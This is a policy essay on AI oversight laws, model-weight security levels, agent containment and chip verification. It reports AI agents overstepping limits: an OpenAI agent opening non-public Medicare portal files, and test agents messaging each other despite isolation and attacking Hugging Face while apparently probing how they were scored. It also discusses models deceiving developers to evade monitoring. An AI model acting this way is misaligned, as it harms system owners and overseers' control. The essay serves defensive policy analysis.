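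The details have been harder to agree on. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Three days later, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

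Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, which would seem to exclude Accenture. The Illinois ban on financial interests might also exclude Accenture as an auditor, depending on how the courts interpret the ban.

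OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising its contracts. It had just fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, California's list of people whom employees can safely tell about a danger doesn't include evaluators. An embedded evaluator will learn much less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

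The accord's signatories have since promised to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but the public commitments don't give the government a right to the findings, so officials may have to wait for the published report.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Depending on the exact dates, the delay had two parts:

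- from the event to OpenAI's discovery of it: 32 to 91 days
- from the discovery to telling Australia: 10 to 40 days.

SB 53 was in force the whole time, but it probably didn't require a report. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Opening files on someone else's portal isn't a critical safety incident unless the agent also deceived OpenAI.

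Earlier drafts of the New York and California legislation might have covered more near misses. The first version of New York's act also covered critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model, according to National Law Review. In California, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This spares companies from reporting trivial incidents but excludes most of the near misses that could warn officials of more serious ones.

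If the definition had covered this case, California's 15-day deadline would have made OpenAI report at most 25 days sooner, and no sooner if it made the discovery on or after 26 August. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by 7 to 37 days. The report would still have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law lets the state pass reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies or to the federal government, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. A useful rule would therefore require the developer to tell the affected system's owner as well as the regulator.

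A whistleblower could have shortened the same part of the delay, since some employees knew from August. But SB 53 wouldn't have protected an employee who contacted the Australian government, and it would have protected one who went to California's attorney general only if they had reasonable cause to believe that there was a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. A yearly audit would most likely have come too late. If OpenAI's framework promised a good procedure for warning victims, an audit might have found beforehand that the company didn't have one.

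None of these would have done much about the first and probably longer part, when OpenAI itself didn't know. An embedded evaluator with access to the agents' logs might have. Even then, a few people can't read everything that thousands of agents do, so they would need software that flags suspicious activity, and OpenAI could run the same software without them. The evaluator's main contribution would be to notice that nobody was looking. (The Australian government could also have caught the agent in its own logs.)

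So the best remedy for this case is a duty to notify the victim within 72 hours that covers unauthorised access to other people's systems. Embedded evaluators are a more speculative addition, but nothing else on the list does much to speed up discovery.

### Who needs the information under each plan

Government access to information is most useful when there are many developers, because a regulator can compare their safeguards and warn the others when one has an accident. Competitors may be slow to warn each other.

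A government can't credibly promise to limit its AI developers under an agreed slowdown if it doesn't know what they are running. It most needs information about internal models, because a company that wanted to evade the limits would do so out of public view. A rival state would still want its own checks, but domestic reporting would let a government find out before signing whether it could keep its promise.

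Government access is a less straightforward goal under the plan for a single leading project. The president would presumably know a lot about a project that the government ran or sponsored, while everyone else might know very little. The state laws would also be much less effective, because they exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the danger is that the people in charge abuse their power, giving them more information about private developers could make things worse. For this plan, the goal should be access for someone outside the project, such as a congressional committee with cleared staff. With that addition, government access seems likely to help rather than harm, and it probably does substantial good under all three plans.

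### Trade secrets, paperwork and rivals

Companies worry that evaluators will carry valuable ideas to competitors. This is reasonable, since a training method can be worth billions and is easy to remember. But one person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

The usual response to confidentiality concerns is to let a few people see everything and publish less of it, as Illinois does with its auditors. Companies have also discussed having staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The first measure could stop employees from speaking frankly. The second also has a drawback, because people who have seen several companies are better at spotting what one of them is missing. A better compromise might be to let a cleared official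 read the full report on the company's premises, so that the company isn't the only judge of what to black out.

Another objection is that these requirements produce paperwork without insight. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Since a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. The fines are also small. New York's original act allowed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The maximum fine for a first violation now equals no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

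Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. This partly answers the objection, but an auditor can confirm that a company ran every test it promised without knowing whether the tests are informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings in which researchers test a model.

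In California, even a dull framework is more useful than it may seem, because breaking it violates the act, and the act protects covered employees who report violations. An engineer who reports that the company skipped a promised test therefore doesn't have to prove that a catastrophe is likely. New York's law also requires a framework, but it dropped the employee protections that were in its first version, which makes the requirement less useful.

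The remaining objection is that disclosure could alarm a rival government. If a developer reports that an internal model has begun to do most of its research, Beijing might decide it has to race harder or steal the model. Silence isn't obviously safer, because a rival that knows nothing may assume the worst. Confidential reports avoid most of the problem, and the state laws already restrict who can read the internal-use summaries. But the summaries will give a few state offices information about the country's most advanced unreleased models, and foreign spies will want to read them.

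## Protecting model weights and data centres

Copying the weights of a company's best model gives a spy the model itself, rather than just the information about it in the company's risk summaries. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief therefore gets nearly all the value of a training run for very little money.

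Stealing a model's weights also removes its safeguards. A developer can monitor how people use its model, block dangerous answers and ban users, but only while it controls access. It can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Nobody can recall a copy once it has spread. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

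### What each plan loses in a leak

Under an agreed slowdown, someone who stole a model's weights could continue developing it from where the signatories stopped, and inspectors who focus on large training runs might not notice. Each signatory therefore relies on the other's security as well as its honesty. After a leak, it might also be hard to tell whether the other side had suffered a theft or had secretly given the model to an ally.

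A single leading project could lose most of its lead in a day if a rival stole its model, although the rival might still lack the chips and know-how to make full use of it. An unnoticed theft would be even worse, because the project could keep taking extra time for safety work after its lead was gone. RAND says that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them.

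A plan that involves many developers relies on rules for companies that thieves would not follow. It also depends on defenders getting new capabilities before attackers do. AISI describes the months before open-weight models catch up as time for cyber defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. Defenders would lose this head start if criminals stole a model in its first week.

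The harm from stolen weights depends on who steals them. A criminal gang could misuse one copy but probably couldn't afford to run a million. A state with a strong AI industry might advance by only a few months. The most worrying thief may be a state that has plenty of chips but can't yet train a frontier model, because the weights are the main thing it lacks.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways of gaining access to model weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and the experts judged which of these methods five classes of attacker could each carry out. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level (SL) at which a developer would need it. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL3.

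| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Several people must approve sensitive actions, software that makes copying harder | 2 |
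| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely separate network, strict limits on suppliers, protection equal to that for Top Secret material | 8 |

From SL3 on, a developer can no longer assume that its own staff are trustworthy. Most employees need to use the model, but hardly any need to read its weights, so the developer can restrict access to the weights without disrupting much work. It can give staff an interface that runs the model and makes the weights hard to copy.

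The limits on outgoing data at SL4 work because the weights are huge and the model's answers are small. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes (2 × 10¹² bytes) and the hardware lets out at most 100 kilobytes (10⁵ bytes) a second. Copying everything would take

2 × 10¹² / 10⁵ = 2 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 230 days, during which someone should notice. At four bytes per token, the same limit lets through 25,000 tokens of answers a second. That's enough for 500 people who each receive 50 tokens a second. A service with 50,000 simultaneous users would need a limit 100 times higher, and the weights could then leave in just over two days. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and nearly free, while others thought them both ineffective and very costly to legitimate users.

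The number of layers can also be misleading. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. These figures assume that the layers fail independently. If one administrator can switch off all eight, a spy can get past them all by recruiting that person.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. Nobody can be very confident that a developer has reached SL5,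 and because the best thieves go unnoticed, the absence of known thefts is only weak evidence that it has.

### New chips and new buildings

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, is trying to make it possible. Thiergart (2025) wrote in *Security* in May 2025 that the group had about 40 people and wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. The group now has 100 people on its technical side alone and is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

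The task force published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. The draft concentrates on measures that developers can't add quickly.

The first of these is chips. SL4 already calls for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, so even someone who controls the computer can't read it. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, some of this protection depends on the computer's main processor. The task force wants an AI chip that stays secure even if an attacker has taken over the rest of the machine or has physical access to it. A new security feature can take years to develop, so AI developers have to ask chip makers for it while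 the chip is still being designed.

Buildings take almost as long. Thiergart and colleagues base their design on the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, with controlled double-door entrances and shielding against stray electronic signals. The weights stay in enclaves, each within a single building, and a physical limit on the outgoing connection makes moving them out very slow. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data on encrypted disks. The limit could rule out training one model across several distant sites, unless developers find a training method that needs much less communication. One speculative idea is for the sites to exchange updates by disk once a day.

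Two of the remaining problems might have no technical solution, or at least none soon. Private companies can't investigate their staff as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private vetting is good enough. They also want developers to screen all outside data for content that could sabotage a model, but admit that nobody can yet do this reliably against a sophisticated adversary.

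The goal is to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. This seems sensible, because developers would make the slow preparations now and accept the most burdensome rules only when they needed them. But the main case the task force has in mind is a company that is close to fully automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If the option became available at the end of 2028 and took six months to activate, SL5 would start in mid-2029, which could easily be too late. One commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what success in AI safety would involve, thinks that if AI will soon speed up research substantially, having extreme security by then is the most important intervention.

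### Where developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on internally deployed models, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, without citing a measurement. Even that may be too high. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. Using a model isn't the same as copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to cover both insiders and suppliers. However, Anthropic has adopted a few SL4 measures, such as letting machines run only approved programs. It also limits outgoing data, but it does so through the network, while SL4 requires the limit to be in hardware.

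Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are easy to confuse with RAND's levels. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the first use of ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. The security half of that standard should stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically target the company. The next level, ASL-4, was supposed to stop states as well. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic was the only developer that said it wanted to protect against states, but it gave too little detail for this to be credible. Google DeepMind's plans only went up to RAND's SL4.

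Anthropic (2026) then rewrote its policy in February. The policy now separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, partly because one company might be unable to reach the highest security standards alone. This is more honest than promising something that RAND considered impossible, but it also means that nobody has promised to keep states out. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* replaces the old promises with dated goals. The company met one of them, which was to start two ambitious security research projects by 2 April 2026. The public version of the roadmap leaves out details that might help attackers, which is reasonable, but every full-time employee can read the complete version, even though the company is also worried about insiders.

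OpenAI's framework requires extra security for models that reach its "Critical" level of capability, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". This matters because a company may never release its most dangerous models, which include versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should list all such models, assess each one and protect the riskiest at SL4 or above. Without these assessments, a company won't know whether an internal model has reached the Critical level.

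Outsiders have little evidence for judging how well AI companies protect their model weights and data centres. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's safety framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C, but these grades are for written plans, and a company with a good plan can still have a badly configured server. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could check whether companies follow their plans. Testing whether the security works, however, would require a team of skilled attackers hired by someone other than the company.

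The US government has started by working on technical standards for high-security AI data centres, which its AI Action Plan calls for (NIST, *Securing AI Data Center*). In July 2026, NIST, the federal standards institute, held a workshop where speakers presented the task force's SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's AI testing centre (agenda, NIST 2026). A few days later, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft analysis of threats and gaps.

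AI data centres need new standards because they differ from ordinary ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that normal monitoring tools may not cope with the volume of data. Shutting down thousands of expensive chips to investigate a possible problem also wastes a great deal of computing time, so operators will be tempted to keep going.

In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Something like this is probably necessary, because no standard will give a company the state's vetting powers or its knowledge of what foreign spies can do.

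### How much time secure weights buy

Even perfect security can't withhold a capability forever, because other developers keep improving their own models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model, uses it internally for three months and then releases it, and an open-weight model matches it four months later. Someone who steals the weights on the day training ends has the capability

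3 + 4 = 7 months

before anyone can download an equivalent. In general, if the developer holds the model for *h* months before release, open models catch up *l* months after release, and the theft happens *k* months after training ends, the thief gains *h* + *l* − *k* months. A theft on the day of release gains four months, and one two months later gains only two. So security matters most in the period when the public doesn't yet know that the model exists.

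How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on what one measures. In AISI's mid-2026 tests of cyber skills, the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, that lag was six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months. Standard public benchmarks may understate the lag, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, which compares them with private benchmarks.

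| Estimate of the lag | Months after release | With three months of internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | 4 | 7 |
| AISI, cyber | 4–7 | 7–10 |
| Epoch AI, cyber | 6–7 | 9–10 |
| Epoch AI's general lag, doubled | 8 | 11 |

It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag has grown slightly from an earlier three months, while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag has shrunk. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

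Seven months is the gain from a single theft, and a stolen model soon becomes outdated. A spy with permanent access can steal each new model as soon as it is ready, so the thief never falls behind. A security programme that may take years to build could therefore prevent more than a seven-month gain. Each month may also become more valuable. If AI systems made research three times as fast, seven months would contain 21 months of progress at the old speed.

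Theft gains a state less when its own developers are close behind. If they would match the model one month after its release, stealing it on the day training ended would gain the state four months rather than seven. Strategists may disagree about the value of security because they disagree about how far behind the likely thief is.

### Copying a model without its weights

A rival can also ask a model many questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it doesn't require access to the weights, so even SL5 security for them wouldn't stop it. The rival still needs chips and a decent model to start from, and usually gets an imperfect imitation.

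RAND's security levels include some protection against rivals using a model's answers to copy it, such as a limit at SL3 on how many answers one account can get. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets that SL5 should protect. But a company that sells answers to millions of people can't also keep them secret. It can look for suspicious patterns of use and check who its customers are, though a determined rival can spread its questions over many accounts. The surest protection is not to release the model, which also means not earning money from it.

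Distillation affects the calculation above, because open-weight developers may keep up partly by training their models on closed models' answers. If they do, protecting outputs better would lengthen the four-month lag, but protecting weights better would not. Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much of the catching up comes from distillation.

The methods that make models better can also leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to these methods and proposes a separate five-level scale for them. Unlike weights, which sit in a single file, the methods are spread over code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. A rival who learns a method still needs time and compute to carry out the training run. So weights are the best place to start, but securing them may not be enough to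 withhold a capability.

### Keeping AI agents inside

Security also has to stop AI agents from leaving the environment their developer put them in. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

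An agent can do this kind of damage while its weights stay on the developer's servers, so a developer that guards only against theft could still have such an accident. But many of the defences are the same. A limit on outgoing data slows a model trying to copy itself as much as it slows a spy, and a list of approved programs restricts both. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as a kind of insider threat, and keep experiments run by AI models outside the enclaves that hold the weights. Their first draft leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions.

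These protections will probably be needed, because an agent differs from a human insider. The developer has chosen to let it in and gives it tools, because it isn't useful without them. It also makes far more attempts. If one run in 100,000 ended in an escape, a company making a million runs a year should expect ten escapes a year. A failure rate that would be excellent for human employees could therefore be unacceptable for agents.

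Cutting off the internet completely would prevent most such escapes, but it would also prevent agents from doing much of the work that companies want from them. As a compromise, developers can start agents with no outside connections and add each connection only after someone has decided that the agent needs it. Developers should also test the barrier by having people or other AI systems try to get out before an agent does.

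### Outside research and competition

Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires direct access to model weights. If developers restrict that access, outsiders can do less of this research, and the public has to rely more on what developers say about their own systems.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments, for independent evaluators and for cyber defenders. None of these groups necessarily needs its own copy of the weights. A researcher can run an experiment on the model inside the protected environment and leave with the results. This would be slower than working on one's own computer, because the SL5 draft requires somebody to test and approve all code that runs near the weights. Outside researchers can also do a lot with open-weight models that are only a few months behind. But they can't use those models to study a problem that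 first appears in the newest one, so developers and governments should agree on how outsiders can work in the protected environment before they restrict access.

The cost of security could also strengthen the largest companies, and few companies would be left if a government made SL5 compulsory for everyone. A programme that costs $500 million a year takes 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but all the revenue of one that earns $500 million, the threshold at which the strictest duties in the American state laws begin.

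But only a handful of models need such protection, and a company that can afford to train one can probably afford much of the security. Smaller developers could rent space in a secure data centre, as they already rent ordinary computing. The government could also pay for some of the shared work, such as research into better chips. These measures would still leave a few data-centre owners with a lot of influence, and they wouldn't resolve the more general worry about concentrated power.

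### Openness

Many people think model weights should ideally be published, not guarded. According to AISI, users can run open-weight models privately and adapt them, nobody can withdraw or change them without warning, and more researchers can examine them. Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more.

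A critic in the same article, Papadatos, calls this overstated. Attackers can change their methods within a week, he says, while a hospital can't change its defences that fast, and the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities. AISI's tests give some support to this concern. Safeguards barely got in the way. One of the two models sometimes refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. The open models were also cheaper to run than the closed models they matched. (They were still well behind the best ones. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models.)

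Securing weights conflicts with openness less than this argument suggests. A developer with good security can still publish a model after defenders have had time to prepare, whereas a theft takes that choice away. RAND's security levels don't apply to models whose weights are already public. The two goals do conflict when a model is too dangerous for anyone to publish, and people disagree about which models are that dangerous. CFG wants research into making open models harder to misuse, partly because this would reduce the pressure to restrict them. If the research succeeded, developers could safely publish more capable models than they can now.

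Until then, security at American companies gains time only if no one else publishes an equally capable model sooner, and it can't stop a developer in Beijing from doing so. Anyone who wants that extra time therefore has a reason to talk to open-weight developers about their release decisions as well as to closed developers about their security.

### The price in speed

Strict security slows researchers down. They wait for approvals, can't use their favourite tools and may have to work in windowless rooms without their phones. RAND found that the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration were also the most controversial among its experts. A company that adopts such measures alone might lose its lead, and perhaps some of its staff, to one that doesn't.

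Whether this is worth it depends on the size of the slowdown and the risk of theft. Suppose security slows research by 10%, so that the company loses 1.2 months of progress in a year. Without it, there is some chance *p* of a theft that wipes out a seven-month advantage. Security pays for itself when

7*p* > 1.2,

or when *p* is above about 17%. If security slowed research by 25%, the company would lose three months, and the risk of theft would have to be above 43%. So badly designed security can be a poor deal even for a company that cares only about its lead. *Closing the AI Security Gap* sensibly recommends asking staff what they could live with before choosing the rules.

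A company will tend to buy too little security, even if it calculates its own potential losses correctly, because it wouldn't bear most of the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else. This is the usual argument for regulation. Here it is also an argument for public money, since a country's companies would fiercely resist a rule that slowed only them.

Still, security has an advantage over most safety measures in a race, because protecting weights stops rivals from copying a company's work, whereas delaying a release to run more tests gives them time. Even a developer that doesn't believe in catastrophic risk has good reasons to want SL3, and a government that sees AI mainly as a contest with China has reasons to want SL5. People who disagree about much else could start building secure data centres now, because those take years, and debate later when the strictest rules should take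 effect.

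## Locating AI chips and verifying what they are used for

Under an agreed slowdown, the US and China would each want to know where the other's AI chips are and what they are computing. Good security keeps thieves out of a data centre, but it doesn't let a rival government see what the owner is doing inside. Each government would need to check both the location and the use of the chips, because the other could declare every chip and still use some to train a forbidden model, or do only permitted work on its declared chips while keeping another 50,000 in a tunnel.

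The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI requires it. Only a few factories in the world can make the chips, so they are easier to track than code and data, which fit on a disk.

### Registries and random checks

The simplest tool is a chip registry like the one Marsh proposed, but keeping it accurate is hard because chips change hands. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells them to computer makers, who sell complete systems to data centres. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told US senators in December 2026 that the company has very little visibility beyond its direct customers, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*.

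Smugglers use this gap. They typically import chips legally into a third country through a shell company, then relabel them and ship them to China, sometimes 10,000 at a time, according to a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In 2025, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion. On 1 December 2026, he acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to a congressman cited in The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026).

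Inspectors can test a registry without visiting every chip. If a fraction *m* of the declared chips is missing, *n* random checks find at least one gap with probability 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. With 1% missing and 300 checks, this is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The size of the registry hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for 20 million chips as for 100,000. Detection is harder when a smaller share of the chips is missing. If 0.1% are missing, 300 checks have only about a 26% chance of finding a missing chip, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to bring that chance back to 95%.

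Inspectors have to pick at random from all the declared chips, though. Suppose 100 sites each declare the same number of chips, and one site is empty. If inspectors save on travel by visiting ten sites and checking 30 chips at each, they still make 300 checks, but they have only a 10% chance of visiting the empty site. Random checks also can't find chips that their owners never registered.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

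Checking from a distance would be much cheaper. A trusted server at a known place sends a challenge to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. The server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 ms, the signal spent at most 5 ms travelling each way, so the chip is within

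5 × 200 = 1,000 km.

Real cables take detours and the equipment needs time to respond, so the chip is usually much nearer than this. Its owner can add delay to make it look farther away, but can't make light go faster. (Radio signals travel through air at about 300,000 km a second, so a verifier who fears a purpose-built radio link should assume 1,500 km.)

A chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 km from Singapore, would need at least 25 ms to reply to a Singapore server by fibre, so a reply within 10 ms would rule out Shenzhen. If the chip were supposed to be in northern Vietnam, close to the Chinese border, a 10 ms reply would not show which side of the border it was on. The verifier would need a server nearby and a much faster reply.

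Engineers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer. Its weak point is that someone who extracts the secret key from a smuggled chip can install it in a device at the approved address, which then responds in the chip's place. The smuggler can also disconnect the chip. A chip that stops responding is suspicious, but it may have just broken.

### Chip tracking in late 2026

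The US may soon require some form of chip tracking. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Lawmakers chose not to require location technology or remote shut-off in that version, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The act wasn't yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

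The department would still have a lot to decide. The bill accepts site inspections, sworn statements by companies or signal-based checks, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Sworn statements depend on the company's honesty, while signal-based checks are the hardest to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, concluded in September that signal-based checks were also the cheapest option. The chip industry's trade association had called the requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Yet Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them.

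Nvidia's later behaviour supports Foster's account. On 30 November, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, or about half a percent of the world's AI chips if there are 20 million. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery. It has already suspended shipments to one customer after learning that it couldn't open certain boxes at a site in Malaysia.

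Location checks don't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, and those chips will pass every location check.

### Ways to check what chips compute

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the problem into four checks:

- that a declared model or output really came from the declared work
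- that the model has the properties the agreement requires, such as a pass on a safety test
- that the owner has declared all the work done in known data centres
- that there are no hidden data centres.

They describe six largely independent layers of verification: chip security features, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle cover all four. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford Martin School report from the same month, also treats human inspectors as a separate mechanism.

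| Method | State of development | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | On sale, but probably hackable by a state | In principle, only a signed result such as "pass" |
| Network taps | Prototypes | The data chips exchange, unless a sealed device analyses it |
| Re-running samples of work | Parts exist, but not a complete trusted system | The code, model and data in each sample, unless the computer that repeats it is sealed |
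| Inspections | Familiar from arms control | The site's layout and equipment |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Could start with little preparation | Whatever staff know, including trade secrets |
| National intelligence | In use | Potentially much more than whether the state is complying |

Features built into chips could reveal the most about what the chips are used for while exposing the fewest secrets. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved software. That software can then sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model. Confidential computing, which the SL5 engineers also want, lets two sides use each other's secrets for one agreed purpose. The owner supplies an encrypted model and the verifier supplies encrypted test questions. The chip then runs a program that both sides have read, and returns only the result. The UK's AISI has piloted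 this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-software organisation.

But today's versions are probably too easy to break. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security technologies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. A state that wanted to cheat would have physical access to the chips and far more resources. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws in finished chips, so Baker and colleagues think reliable on-chip verification might require replacing millions of chips. China would also have to trust American-designed chips, and the US would have to trust Huawei's.

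Devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them purely for security and add them to existing data centres. Network taps copy the data that chips exchange, and power meters show roughly how hard the chips are working. If a site draws 100 megawatts and its declared work accounts for only 80, the owner would need to explain the other 20.

The verifier can then repeat a sample of the declared work:

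1. The owner hands over a digital fingerprint of every job's inputs and outputs.
2. The verifier picks a few jobs at random.
3. A separate, trusted computer repeats them.
4. If an output doesn't match its fingerprint, the declaration was false.

The verifier needs to repeat only a small fraction of the jobs. If it checks one job in 1,000 and a secret training run requires 3,000 false records, the chance of missing them all is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Rounding differences can make the same job give slightly different outputs each time, so the owner has to use software that always produces the same result. At the AI company Thinking Machines, such software reportedly runs only about 5% slower.

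A match shows that the declared program ran. Someone still has to read the program and decide whether the agreement allows it, and its author may have disguised what it does. The trusted computer also has access to the owner's model and perhaps customers' private questions. The two sides could keep this computer in a sealed room with a strict limit on outgoing data, as at SL4. At 1,000 bits a second, a model of one trillion bytes would take about 250 years to leak, but a page describing a new training method, at about 16,000 bits, would take about 16 seconds.

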